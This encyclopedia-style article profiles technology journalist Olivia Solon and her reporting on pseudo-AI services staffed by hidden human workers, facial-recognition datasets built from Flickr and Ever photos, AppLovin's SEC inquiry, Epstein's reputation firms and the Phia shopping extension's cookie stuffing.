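# Olivia Solon: technology journalist at Wired UK, The Guardian, NBC News and Bloomberg

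## Career and beats

Olivia Solon is a technology journalist based in Britain. She works for Bloomberg News, and previously wrote and edited for Wired UK, The Guardian and NBC News. She reports mostly on technology companies, and has covered AI since at least 2017. In 2018 she wrote for The Guardian about pseudo-AI, services that companies present as automated while people secretly do some or all of the work. At NBC News she investigated how IBM and the photo app Ever used people's pictures, and reported on the surveillance company AnyVision. At Bloomberg she covered deepfakes in a Slovak election. Deepfakes are AI-made audio, images or video that show real people saying or doing things they didn't say or do.

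Understanding much of this work requires a few definitions. Training data are the examples an AI system learns from, so a company that wants software to tell faces apart first needs many photographs of faces. Facial recognition software compares images of faces, either to confirm a person's identity, as when unlocking a phone, or to identify someone, such as a stranger in a crowd. Most of the public argument is about the second use. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as a face, iris or fingerprint, that can identify a person. Collecting such data makes news in large part because a person can't replace a stolen iris scan the way they can change a stolen password.

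### Trade magazines and Wired UK

Before Wired, Solon spent five years as a business journalist covering media and marketing, according to *Olivia Solon*, a HuffPost contributor profile from her time at Wired. Roush (2022), in *Bloomberg hires Solon for tech team in London*, writes that she was a reporter at Media and Marketing Magazine and then editor of Cream, at the company C Squared. The HuffPost profile also lists Media Week. She holds a master's degree in journalism from Goldsmiths, University of London.

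Solon was news editor, then associate editor, then deputy editor at Wired UK. The HuffPost profile lists her subjects at the time as technology, science, health, startups and digital culture. AI and robotics would have fitted within that range. One search found no signed Wired UK articles by her on either subject, but that is weak evidence that she wrote none.

Solon then held two more jobs in London, first as tech editor of Mirror Online and then as innovations editor at Bloomberg, in her first period there. Published accounts give the order of these early jobs but not their dates.

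### The Guardian

Solon moved to San Francisco as a senior technology reporter for The Guardian, and her beat shifted to the power of large technology companies. The Wired profile had listed topics, but Roush, in *NBC hires Solon as editor of tech news investigations*, describes her Guardian subject as the way Silicon Valley's giants "increasingly shape our political systems, cities, social interactions, economies".

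Solon's earliest traceable work on AI dates from 2017, when she wrote about Way of the Future, a religion founded around AI by Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving cars. Levandowski was both its chief executive and president. Dezeen quoted from papers filed with the state of California in September 2015, which gave the organisation's mission as promoting "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and, through worship of it, improving society. Wired's Backchannel, rather than Solon, had found the papers. ITPro's *Could you worship an AI god?* reported that Levandowski had left Google to start the self-driving truck company Otto, had then moved to Uber, and was by that time caught up in a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving car division.

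As an AI story this was slight, because there was no system to examine and Dezeen noted that nothing was known about the Godhead beyond what the filing disclosed. Mind Matters (2024), in an opinion piece hostile to the venture, reported that Levandowski had revived the church in 2023 and that ChatGPT had written its scripture, *Transmorphosis*. Solon's pseudo-AI article came a year after the Levandowski one and covered something already being sold to readers.

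Another Guardian article, published on 18 December 2017, drew Solon into a dispute over the White Helmets, volunteers who pull people out of bombed buildings in Syria. According to The National's summary of her findings, Kremlin-friendly outlets such as Russia Today and Sputnik, along with a loose coalition of activists, bloggers and trolls, had attacked the group since Russian forces joined the war in September 2015.

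One of the writers whom Solon had emailed with questions replied publicly in Transcend's *How the Mainstream Media Whitewashed Al-Qaeda and the White Helmets in Syria*. The article calls the White Helmets "gross caricatures of rescuers", compares them unfavourably with medics the writer had known in Gaza, and dismisses Solon as a tech writer who did not understand Middle East geopolitics. But Solon was writing about how a set of accusations spread online, which is a suitable subject for a technology reporter, and her lack of a Middle East background would not mean that the campaign did not exist. Snopes found no credible evidence linking the White Helmets to terrorism, though it listed Solon's article among its sources and so is not a fully independent check on it.

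### NBC News

NBC News hired Solon, again in San Francisco, as editor of tech investigations in its business, media and tech unit. When April Glaser joined the small team from Slate, Next TV's *Glaser Joins NBC News’ Tech Investigative Team* named only Solon and Cyrus Farivar as her new colleagues. The IBM and Ever stories date from this period.

Solon talked about her working methods in September 2020 on OnePitch's *Coffee with a Journalist*, a podcast in which Beck Bamberger asks reporters about their beats and inboxes. According to the show notes, she prefers tips to press releases and pitches, and she also discussed her recent coverage of Facebook and claims of racial bias. Good tips tend to come from people who have seen what a company hasn't announced, and the Bloomberg investigation of the shopping app Phia, six years later, depended on such people.

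In June 2021, *NBC's Solon shifts to tech investigations reporting* (Ahmed, 2021) announced that Solon would move to the UK that July and that her role would shift "to reporting only". She gave up editing but stayed on the same investigations team.

### Bloomberg

Bloomberg hired Solon in April 2022 to write and edit for its London tech team, including features and investigations. Fortune's *Olivia Solon*, a list of her syndicated Bloomberg stories, includes stories about TikTok's statement that it had turned down a Chinese request for a stealth propaganda account, and about a lawsuit accusing Meta of amplifying hate speech during Ethiopia's civil war. NDTV's *Olivia Solon Bloomberg* includes stories about protests by Amazon warehouse workers in about 40 countries and an open letter to Google's chief executive, signed by almost 1,400 employees, about the handling of 12,000 job cuts. In June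 2025 she wrote about biometric data in a story on the British launch of the eye-scanning Orb from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity.

In October 2025 Solon reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had been looking into the mobile advertising company AppLovin. Bloomberg's *AppLovin Probed by SEC Over Its Data-Collection Practices* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The allegation was that AppLovin had broken its agreements with partner platforms to target advertising more precisely. Osipov, writing for the investment site Oninvest, explained that the practice at issue, fingerprinting, involves collecting unique user identifiers from other platforms without permission and using them to follow the same person across apps and websites. Apple bans it in the App Store, and Google's rules banned it until February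 2025.

According to Osipov, the SEC was responding to a whistleblower's complaint and to reports from short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls. AppLovin's shares fell on the news. The company said only that it regularly dealt with regulators and would disclose anything material. It had hired a law firm months earlier to investigate the short-sellers' activity, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether AppLovin’s Targeted Advertising Violated Platform Partners’ Service Agreements*. On 15 October Solon (2025) posted on social media another Bloomberg story, which reported that AppLovin had shut down a product that users and short-sellers had linked to apps downloading themselves onto phones without consent.

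Bloomberg then asked the SEC for its documents on the case. The agency refused, and in a February 2026 letter it told Bloomberg that releasing staff correspondence might harm an "active and ongoing enforcement investigation", according to Reuters' *SEC probe involving AppLovin still active, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That August AppLovin told investors that the inquiry was over and that the SEC was recommending no action. The company called it a voluntary request for information that it had never considered material, according to LongPort's *AppLovin (Trans)*, a summary of the earnings call. The SEC's letter described the matter in stronger terms and supports Solon's report that an investigation existed.

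**Epstein's reputation firms.** On 14 February 2026 Bloomberg published Solon's account of how Jeffrey Epstein tried to bury news of his 2008 conviction for child sex offences. It drew on emails that the US Department of Justice had released the month before. *New emails show how Epstein used the media to rehab his reputation* (Tani, 2026), published in Semafor six days earlier, had already used the emails to describe his search-engine tactics and media connections. Solon's story, which NDTV republished as *Epstein Paid Reputation Firms To Bury Coverage Of Child Sex Offences*, went through his contractors one by one.

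Al Seckel ran an effort to push bad results about Jeffrey Epstein off the first page of Google. He described teams in the Philippines that constantly rewrote and linked pages to move them up or down the rankings. They also promoted pages about other people with the same name, including a sports blogger and a hair transplant doctor. On Wikipedia they tried to soften "girls" to "escorts", but volunteer editors reversed the changes within minutes. Seckel claimed that the team eventually managed to "hack" some editors' internet addresses and lock them out. He may have exaggerated, since he was reporting success to people who were paying for it. Wikipedia's public logs do show blocked editors, but some were blocked for making the article too flattering.

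Reputation Changer put Epstein's name through what it called an ethics committee, then took the work for $12,500 in the first month and $8,500 a month after that. Integrity Defenders accepted a contract worth $2,449. Reputation.com, Infuse Creative and Five Blocks declined. Infuse Creative's founder wrote that the company would help someone wrongly accused but would have to pass if the allegations were true. The refusals are perhaps the most useful part of the story, because they show that firms in this trade could find out who the client was and turn him down.

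The Phia investigation, the most technical of the three, concerns a browser extension that finds discount codes while people shop for clothes. Retailers pay a commission to whoever sends them a buyer, and they identify the sender by a cookie, a small tracking file in the buyer's browser. Phia's partners' contracts allowed it to set a cookie only if the shopper had clicked on a Phia link or used a Phia coupon. Setting one anyway is called cookie stuffing, and it can replace the cookie of whoever actually sent the buyer and divert their commission.

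Bloomberg's first story, in July 2026, was based on tests across more than 50 websites. At checkout, Phia's extension opened a background tab and inserted Phia's cookie into the sale. Fortune reported that Bloomberg ran the tests alongside Capital One Shopping, which offers a competing extension, and the advertising researcher Ben Edelman. Phia blamed a software bug that it said it had learned of "within the last 24 hours".

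In August, Solon, Bengani and Kao (2026) reported in *Phoebe Gates knew Phia shopping app took credit for sales it didn’t* that the founders, Phoebe Gates and Sophia Kianni, had known about the practice for at least seven months. They drew on internal Slack messages, people with knowledge of the matter, a screenshot of a company dashboard and Phia's old source code. The dashboard had a remote switch labelled "enable coupon auto drop", which was on from 10 December until 7 July, the day Bloomberg first asked for comment. In a December exchange, a developer told Gates that cookies were being set when the coupon box appeared, even if the shopper ignored it. Gates replied that "we should capture every transaction if the cookie drop was working". The code contained similar features. One, called "passive trigger", set a new cookie every two hours on major sites where the user had previously interacted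 with Phia. Another set a new cookie when the shopper clicked anywhere on the page after the box appeared, even to close it.

Phia said that Gates had been worried about a broken pop-up that kept users from seeing coupons. That may explain how the exchange began, but it doesn't account for a named switch, and Phia declined to comment on the other features. Its account of the revenue is better supported. Average daily revenue fell from about $80,000 to between $10,000 and $28,000 after the features were turned off, and a Phia data scientist estimated that cookie stuffing accounted for about 51% of the merchandise value the company took credit for in June. Phia called the estimate preliminary and overstated, and said it had disabled most of its other ways of earning money at the same time. The fall in revenue of 65% or more is consistent with that explanation, since it is steeper than the 51%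 estimate alone would suggest.

The affiliate network Impact.com suspended Phia from its marketplace after the July story and began reallocating unpaid commissions. Phia started reversing transactions and said it would hire a head of compliance.

Solon had done all this while also editing other people's copy. In October 2026 she gave up editing, as she had at NBC five years before, and became a senior reporter. Roush (2026), in *Solon moves to senior reporter role at Bloomberg*, quotes her explaining that she would have more freedom for the investigations and scoops she had been trying to fit in around "the firehose of daily edits".

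## People doing work sold as AI

On 6 July 2018 The Guardian published Solon's article on pseudo-AI. Solon argued that AI services are so hard to build that some start-ups had found it cheaper to have people imitate the software than to write it. The article drew on several years of other journalists' work. Axios' *What we're reading*, a summary from the same month, credits The Wall Street Journal with finding that some email apps let humans read private messages, and Ars Technica with reporting that the expenses company Expensify paid people to decipher receipts. It also credits Recode with reporting on the staff behind Facebook's assistant M, and Bloomberg with a 2016 profile of overworked employees who impersonated chatbots. Together, these reports made the practice look common across the industry.

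Human labour is a cheap way to start a service but an expensive way to expand it, because software costs a lot to write and little to run, while a person costs about as much for the millionth receipt as for the first. Quartz added that venture capitalists are much less eager to fund technology that depends partly on people. A start-up that relies on human workers therefore has a reason to hide them from investors, whose money might pay for the software to replace them.

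People were passed off as machines long before the AI industry existed. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* goes back to the Mechanical Turk, a robed chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in the early 1770s. Von Kempelen would open it to show the clockwork while a human player hid in a chamber under the board. Amazon later gave the same name to an online marketplace where companies pay people small sums for tasks that need human judgement.

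### Four practices

People work behind AI products for several reasons, and most of them are honest.

One reason companies use people in place of software is to test a product that doesn't exist yet. In the Wizard of Oz technique, a hidden person plays the part of the machine so that the company can see what users ask for and how they react. If the users know about the person, it is a disclosed prototype. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the usual form as a "closed beta", in which a small group of fully informed employees or volunteers use the system. Facebook's M was similar in some ways. Facebook gave it to a limited number of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and operators stepped in when the software went wrong. Facebook shut it down in 2018.

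People also label training data. Before software can learn to find the total on a receipt, someone has to mark the total on many receipts. The software still produces the customer's result. Other workers check a system's output and correct its errors. Such checking is common where mistakes have serious consequences.

Only hidden labour, which the company conceals from customers or investors, makes a service pseudo-AI.

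The difference between checking an AI system's work and doing hidden labour for it is one of degree, and depends mostly on how often people step in. Amazon's Just Walk Out system let shoppers take goods off the shelf and leave, and billed them automatically. An anonymous source told The Information that the system needed as many as 700 human reviews for every 1,000 transactions. Amazon disputed that account and told Scientific American that it used "far fewer" workers than reported, but wouldn't give numbers. An Amazon vice president wrote, correctly, that human reviewers are common in any AI system that values accuracy, but whether the system can fairly be called "automatic" depends on the rate of review. The word is fair if people review seven sales in a thousand, but not if they review seven in ten. Companies that defend themselves by pointing to ordinary quality control ought to publish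 the rate.

### Expensify's receipts

Expensify's SmartScan feature reads the merchant, date and price from a photo of a receipt. In November 2017 Rochelle LaPlante, who did paid tasks on Mechanical Turk, found an Uber receipt there with the passenger's full name and the pickup and drop-off addresses. LaPlante also gave Quartz screenshots of other receipts, including a Riyadh hotel invoice showing the guest's name, bank account number and bar bill. She told The Outline that most of the tasks paid two cents or less per receipt.

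The company's chief executive, David Barrett, said it had never meant to hide its human workers. In Business Insider's *Expensify CEO says its 'automated' service is 'proud' to use humans* (2017), he explained that "automated" meant users didn't have to type in the information themselves, and that how this happened was "a technical detail". He was partly right, because Expensify already told customers on its website that one of its "secure technicians" would review any receipt the software couldn't read. A careful customer would have known that a person might see a receipt, but not that the person might be anyone with a Mechanical Turk account. So Expensify misled its users more about who read their receipts than about how much the software could do.

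Barrett's blog put the number affected at "less than 0.00004%" of users, none of them paying customers. Business Insider reported the company's figure as about 1 in 25,000, which is 0.00004, or 0.004%, so the blog post probably put a percent sign after a plain fraction. Quartz gave Expensify 4.5 million users, of whom the blog's percentage would be about two people and 1 in 25,000 would be 180. Big Tech Question (2017) reported evidence of thousands of receipts on Mechanical Turk, going back to at least September. Barrett attributed the early receipts to tests that used only those of Expensify's own staff. The company said customers' receipts followed from 15 to 23 November, and that every worker on the marketplace could see them for one day of that period.

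The harm was that strangers saw names, addresses and at least one bank account number, and the people concerned had no say in it. None of these reports describes anyone misusing a receipt. Barrett replied that receipts are "literally garbage" because people throw them away, which is a poor answer to someone whose account number was exposed. Expensify's remedy, Private SmartScan, would let companies choose their own transcribers. The Outline objected that an employer would have to sign up and pay for it, even though the details on the receipts belong to employees. Employees who disliked the arrangement could avoid it only by typing in each receipt by hand.

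### Edison Software and the emails

Edison Software wanted its email app to suggest replies. MacRumors' *Some Third-Party Email Apps Let Employees Read User Emails* (2018), which summarises The Wall Street Journal's investigation, says that Edison employees read the emails of hundreds of users to develop the feature. Employees at another company, Return Path, had read about 8,000 full emails two years earlier to train its software. Neither company had asked users for specific permission. Both said that their user agreements covered the practice and that the employees who read the emails were bound by strict protocols. Edison also redacted users' information.

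The Next Web's *How bad AI marketing led humans to take on robots' jobs* (2018) treats Edison as a case of the Wizard of Oz technique, which seems like a stretch. The article says Edison's engineers read messages and corrected the software when its suggested replies were irrelevant. Such correction is supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for the software to learn from, and it belongs with labelling and checking. The article doesn't describe anyone at Edison writing replies and passing them off as the machine's. Its better point is that the engineers did this work with live customer mail.

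So Edison's users had good reason to complain that they hadn't known people were reading their emails, but little reason to complain that the AI was fake. Engineers told the Journal that they had signed confidentiality agreements and used computers that blocked downloads. Those measures reduce the chance of a leak, but users still hadn't agreed to have their emails read. Neither had the people who wrote to them, who had never seen Edison's terms.

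### When disclosure is enough

The complaints in these cases are that a company lied about what its technology could do and that strangers saw private data. Either can occur without the other. Scientific American mentions a comedy special whose makers presented it as an AI imitation of the late George Carlin, until one of them admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes. The audience was deceived about the technology, but none of their private data was exposed. With Edison, the complaint was mainly that strangers saw private data.

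False claims about capability hurt investors most directly, but they also hurt honest competitors, who have to raise money against rivals claiming impossible results. Axios connected Solon's article to the fear of an "AI winter", a collapse in funding after the technology disappoints. On privacy, the IAPP cites research from Osaka University finding that people disclose more to an AI than to another person, especially sensitive information. If so, the pretence leads users to reveal information they would have kept from a human reader.

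Product designers reply that all this is normal. The IAPP, which called Solon's article excellent, also said human prototyping is common because AI needs large amounts of example data, which people have to produce and correct. Developers can use public or artificial data instead, but it may not resemble what real users type. This is a good defence of prototypes but a much weaker one of a finished product whose customers don't know about the workers, and the IAPP itself says that, ideally, the public never encounters a pseudo-AI. The Next Web pointed out that the temporary workers may never leave if the software never gets good enough.

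Disclosure answers the privacy complaint when users can refuse and are told, before they hand anything over, that people may read it and roughly who those people are. It answers the complaint about capability when the people relying on the claim, such as investors, learn how much of the work the software does, which someone using an email app doesn't need to know. A sentence in a privacy policy won't correct a false pitch to a venture fund, and an honest pitch won't help someone whose hotel bill is on Mechanical Turk.

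Companies that skip this step also take a legal risk. The IAPP notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose privacy policy suggests that only machines will see customers' data. The IAPP advises businesses that buy from AI start-ups to demand a warranty that the AI is real.

### The Nate prosecution

The clearest later case of alleged hidden labour is Nate, a shopping app that Albert Saniger founded in 2018. Users could tap "buy" on a pair of sneakers on any shop's website, and Nate would choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and complete the order. Saniger told investors that AI did this. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged him with securities and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. He has pleaded not guilty, and the details below are the government's account.

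According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the most important sites. Workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were then placing virtually all of the orders by hand, a gap that his qualifications about declined cards and sold-out goods could not explain. Within weeks, two funds invested $4 million each. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The company's next funding round closed that month and raised about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

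The SEC also says that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders workers were to complete promptly. Most of Nate's staff didn't know that people were doing the work either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the figures a "trade secret".

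Nate eventually automated a significant share of its orders with bots, which it deployed in autumn 2021. Bots are simpler programs that can only shop on websites engineers have prepared them for. Saniger had dismissed them when pitching to early investors, saying they crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. So according to the government, investors still weren't getting what they had paid for.

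After The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, Saniger said that Nate used people only for payment risks, data labelling, training and "edge cases", according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). These are all legitimate uses, and the defence would have been good if the edge cases had been rare. Nate failed to raise its next round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

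Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, calls this the first fraud case over AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settle. The firm sees little new law in the case and compares it to that of Theranos, the blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified machines from other manufacturers. As of June 2026, pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November.

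The indictment and the SEC's suit deal only with investors. But Nate's users also believed that software was doing their shopping, and the contractors who completed their purchases presumably handled their names, addresses and payment details, which raises the same privacy concern as the Expensify affair.

### ChatGPT's human readers

When Solon's article appeared in 2018, conversational software worked only within narrow limits, and a company might well have needed a person to write the replies. Software can now write them, so the pseudo-AI of 2018 doesn't show what AI can do today, but people still read users' conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises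 a set of ChatGPT replies. Among other things, the ratings train the model to flatter users less and not to present itself as human.

The complaint about fake capability doesn't apply here, since the model writes the replies and the contractors grade them. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) argues for calm because nobody hacked anything, no access control failed, and human rating is a standard part of training large language models. Cornelißen sees the programme's size and its use of real chats as the new elements.

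The privacy complaint is harder to dismiss. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which can include where the person lives. OpenAI runs conversations through a filter meant to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written. Someone who works with the prompts said users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

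OpenAI does disclose the practice to some extent. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out. On a help page, OpenAI adds that authorised personnel may access content to improve the models, again unless the user has opted out, and asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". That is more candid than Edison's defence in 2018, and it gives users a way to refuse. But the warning is on a help page, and people use ChatGPT as a therapist. A user who asks the chatbot to keep a secret evidently hasn't absorbed the warning. If the standard is telling people before they share anything, OpenAI's notice falls short for those users, even if it proves legally sufficient.

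In September two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

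## Personal photos used to train facial recognition

In 2019 Solon published two NBC News investigations into the photographs that companies use to develop facial recognition. IBM had taken nearly a million pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The photographers had posted them under licences that let other people reuse them, but many had never imagined they would be used this way. Another company, Ever, had taken millions of faces from albums that customers kept in its storage app and hadn't offered to strangers.

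### How IBM built Diversity in Faces

Many Flickr users shared their photos under Creative Commons licences, standard permissions that let others reuse a work on stated conditions, such as crediting its author. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a collection of about 100 million pictures that people had uploaded over the previous decade, according to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in one of the lawsuits over IBM's dataset.

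IBM's researchers started from Yahoo's collection. As Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) explain in *Diversity in Faces*, their software followed each photo's web address and downloaded the photo only if it had a Creative Commons licence. It then searched for faces and threw out any that were small, blurred, in black and white or turned away from the camera. That left about 970,000 images.

The software described each remaining face in ten ways. It measured distances and proportions between points such as the corners of the eyes and the chin, compared the left half of the face with the right, and estimated skin colour, age and gender. IBM released the results in January 2019.

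Diversity in Faces was meant to help reduce bias in facial recognition. Researchers were training and testing the software on collections of photos that didn't represent the public. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known early test set, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin. In another, AgeDB, about 95% had lighter skin. Software trained on such pictures tends to make more mistakes with people who are underrepresented in them. IBM's researchers argued that before anyone could build a balanced collection, they needed a way to measure how varied faces are, so Diversity in Faces was mainly a tool for studying the problem. They admitted that their own images weren't fully balanced, because Flickr's users weren't, and that the age-guessing software they had borrowed was "not likely to be fair".

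News coverage often described the project as IBM training facial recognition on Flickr photos, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Merler testified that the measurements were meant to help other researchers check their own datasets and were "never intended to identify any particular individual". That is IBM's account of its own motives, but the design of the dataset fits it. Still, the researchers also hoped to speed up work on "more fair and accurate face recognition systems", so people who oppose the technology had reason to object to the project. Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* quotes Woody Hartzog, a law professor interviewed by NBC News, who called facial recognition harmful when inaccurate and "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". On that view, removing bias from the software makes it more dangerous as well as fairer.

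To get the dataset from IBM, applicants had to fill in a questionnaire and agree to use it only for non-commercial research and never to identify anyone. But in February 2019, IBM gave a copy to Benjamin Skrainka, a contractor designing tests for Microsoft to compare facial recognition products, including one that Microsoft was considering acquiring. Skrainka dropped the pictures because they didn't look enough like passport photos. It's hard to see how vetting a possible acquisition counts as non-commercial research.

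### Getting a photo removed

IBM told reporters that people could opt out. To do so, photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, but IBM hadn't revealed whose pictures it had used, as Price (2019) pointed out in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*. NBC News partly filled this gap with a tool that let people check whether the dataset included photos from a given Flickr username. Jessamyn West, a community technologist, tried it and found a picture of a junior-high friend's family, CBS News reported.

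The tool helped photographers much more than the people in their pictures. West knew her own Flickr username, but her friend's relatives could have searched only if they knew that she had photographed them and what her username was.

Finding the photos didn't guarantee their removal either. According to Robitzki, NBC News reported that IBM deleted only four of one photographer's more than 1,000 pictures. Deleting photos at IBM also wouldn't have removed copies that other researchers had already downloaded. Axios counted 15 of West's images in the set. In its article *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images*, she said she worried less about her own photos than about "mission creep", in which people give permission for one purpose and others stretch it to cover another.

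### Licensed by the photographer

NBC News said in its headline that companies had "scraped" photos without consent. In *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (Harlow, 2019), the health lawyer David Harlow called the coverage hyperbole and suggested the headline might deserve a "pants on fire" rating. He wrote that the photos were licensed, not scraped.

The photos were both scraped and licensed. Scraping usually means using software to collect material from websites in bulk, as IBM did when its software worked through Yahoo's list of addresses. A licence determines whether the collector has permission. Harlow is right that "scraped" sounds like theft, and people who read only the headline could have missed that the photographers had allowed reuse.

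It's less clear that IBM kept to the terms. Many of the licences require credit to the photographer, and Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that IBM gave none. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, has said that a link to a page with the photographer's details can sometimes be enough. The dataset contained Flickr addresses, so IBM may have had a defence if those addresses led to pages that named the photographer.

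The bigger weakness in Harlow's argument is that a Creative Commons licence covers the copyright in a photo, which normally belongs to the photographer, and doesn't establish whether the person in it consented. Axios noted that the people shown in the Flickr photos hadn't consented to anything. According to the court record, Tim Janecyk, one of the people who sued, photographs strangers on the streets of Chicago, and IBM's dataset included 24 of his photos. He doesn't know the names of most of the people he photographed, and could hardly have asked them whether IBM could measure their faces.

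### The lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people and get a written release before it obtains their biometric data. The act covers scans of "face geometry" but excludes photographs, so IBM's measurements of faces were a greater legal risk than its copying of the pictures.

Steven Vance, an Illinois resident with at least 61 photos in the dataset, sued IBM in January 2020. In the complaint, *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020), he asked for $5,000 per violation and an order making IBM delete the data, warn everyone who had received it and retrieve the copies. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead that year. In May 2023 the plaintiffs agreed to drop the claims, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims* (2023), so the courts never ruled on whether IBM had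 broken the law.

Vance and Janecyk also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. The case against FaceFirst, a facial recognition company, ended by agreement too. Microsoft and Amazon won their cases on the same day in October 2022 because the Illinois act doesn't apply to conduct outside the state. The Microsoft downloads took place in Washington and New York. The Washington court held that even if Microsoft had stored encrypted fragments of the file in Chicago, the connection to Illinois would be too slight. It explicitly declined to rule on Microsoft's other arguments about the consent rule. It also rejected a claim that Microsoft had profited unfairly, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the company gained anything from their biometric data.

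Google won on similar grounds in March 2024, but the plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and that December the judge allowed a narrower version to proceed. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reported that the parties then settled on undisclosed terms. These outcomes mostly show how little a state law can do once a dataset has passed through several companies in other states, and they don't vindicate IBM's use of the photos.

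### Ever's private albums

Solon and Cyrus Farivar, her colleague on NBC's investigations team, reported that the company behind the storage app Ever had used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition software that it offered to businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later made its own detailed allegations in a complaint against the company, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*. The company settled the case.

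About 12 million people installed Ever after its launch in 2015. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which grouped a user's photos by the faces in them and let the user tag each face with a name such as "Jane" or "Mom". To group the photos, the software computed a face embedding, a list of numbers that represents a face. Two photos of the same person should produce more similar lists than photos of different people.

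Software learns to make better embeddings when it sees several pictures of each of many people, with some indication of which pictures show the same person. This makes a private family album more useful for training than a public photo collection. Ever's customers had grouped their photos this way by tagging their relatives, and Everalbum chose faces for training from people who had at least a minimum number of tagged images. IBM's dataset had no such groupings, and an intern at Microsoft Research decided not to use it because it lacked multiple photos of the same person.

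Friends first ran on publicly available software. Everalbum then began developing its own, and between September 2017 and August 2019 it built four training datasets by combining millions of customers' faces with public images. The FTC described whose photos each dataset included and how the company used the results.

| Dataset | Ever users whose photos the company left out | What the company did with the resulting software |
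|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | No exclusion by location | Discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | Those it believed lived in the US or EU | Discarded it after testing |
| June 2018 | Those it believed lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Sent it to a US standards institute for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Those who hadn't switched on face recognition | Used it in Ever and in its product for businesses |

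The business product, sold as Ever AI and later Paravision, was for uses such as security, access control and payments. Everalbum had a partial defence, because the FTC found that it hadn't shared customers' photos or personal information with the businesses that bought the software. And the only dataset the FTC tied to the commercial product came from users who had turned on face recognition.

But Everalbum had asked those users only whether they wanted Ever to "automatically create albums of you and your friends". The pop-up message didn't mention training, or software for other companies. On its help page, the company also told users that by turning the feature on they confirmed they had "the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos". Few people ask everyone they photograph for permission to create face embeddings. So Everalbum, like IBM, relied on the permission of whoever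 had the photo, and the people in it had no say.

### What the FTC charged

NBC News had focused on the use of private photos for training. The FTC described that use at length, but its two charges were about false statements to customers.

When Everalbum launched its Friends feature, it switched on face recognition for every user of the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began using a pop-up to ask users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the EU for permission. That July it published a help page implying that face recognition ran only when a user had enabled it. This was untrue for users elsewhere until April 2019, when the company extended the pop-up to them.

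About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 users who made a choice turned face recognition off. The FTC took this as a sign that people care about the issue, but the 300,000 were a small fraction of the 12 million who had installed the app, and the rest might have chosen differently.

The other charge concerned photos that Everalbum kept after users deactivated their accounts, as about 36,000 people had done since January 2017. A message warned them that they would "permanently lose access" to their pictures, and the company told customers who asked that deactivation would delete everything. Until at least October 2019, however, it kept all the photos indefinitely.

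Neither charge against Everalbum was simply for training on customers' photos, so a company that did the same training but made no false promises might have avoided both.

The FTC announced the settlement in January 2021 and made it final after a public comment period. Neither its complaint nor its announcements of the case mention NBC News, so it's unclear whether the article prompted the investigation.

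### Deleting the model as well as the photos

The settlement required Everalbum to delete three kinds of material. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, the face embeddings of people who hadn't expressly consented, and all models developed even partly with users' photos. The last and broadest category appears to cover even the August 2019 software, which Everalbum had built from the faces in the albums of users who had clicked "Yes".

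The order, which was to last 20 years, also required Everalbum to get express consent before using customers' biometric data in any future consumer app. It included no fine, though later violations could cost up to $43,280 each.

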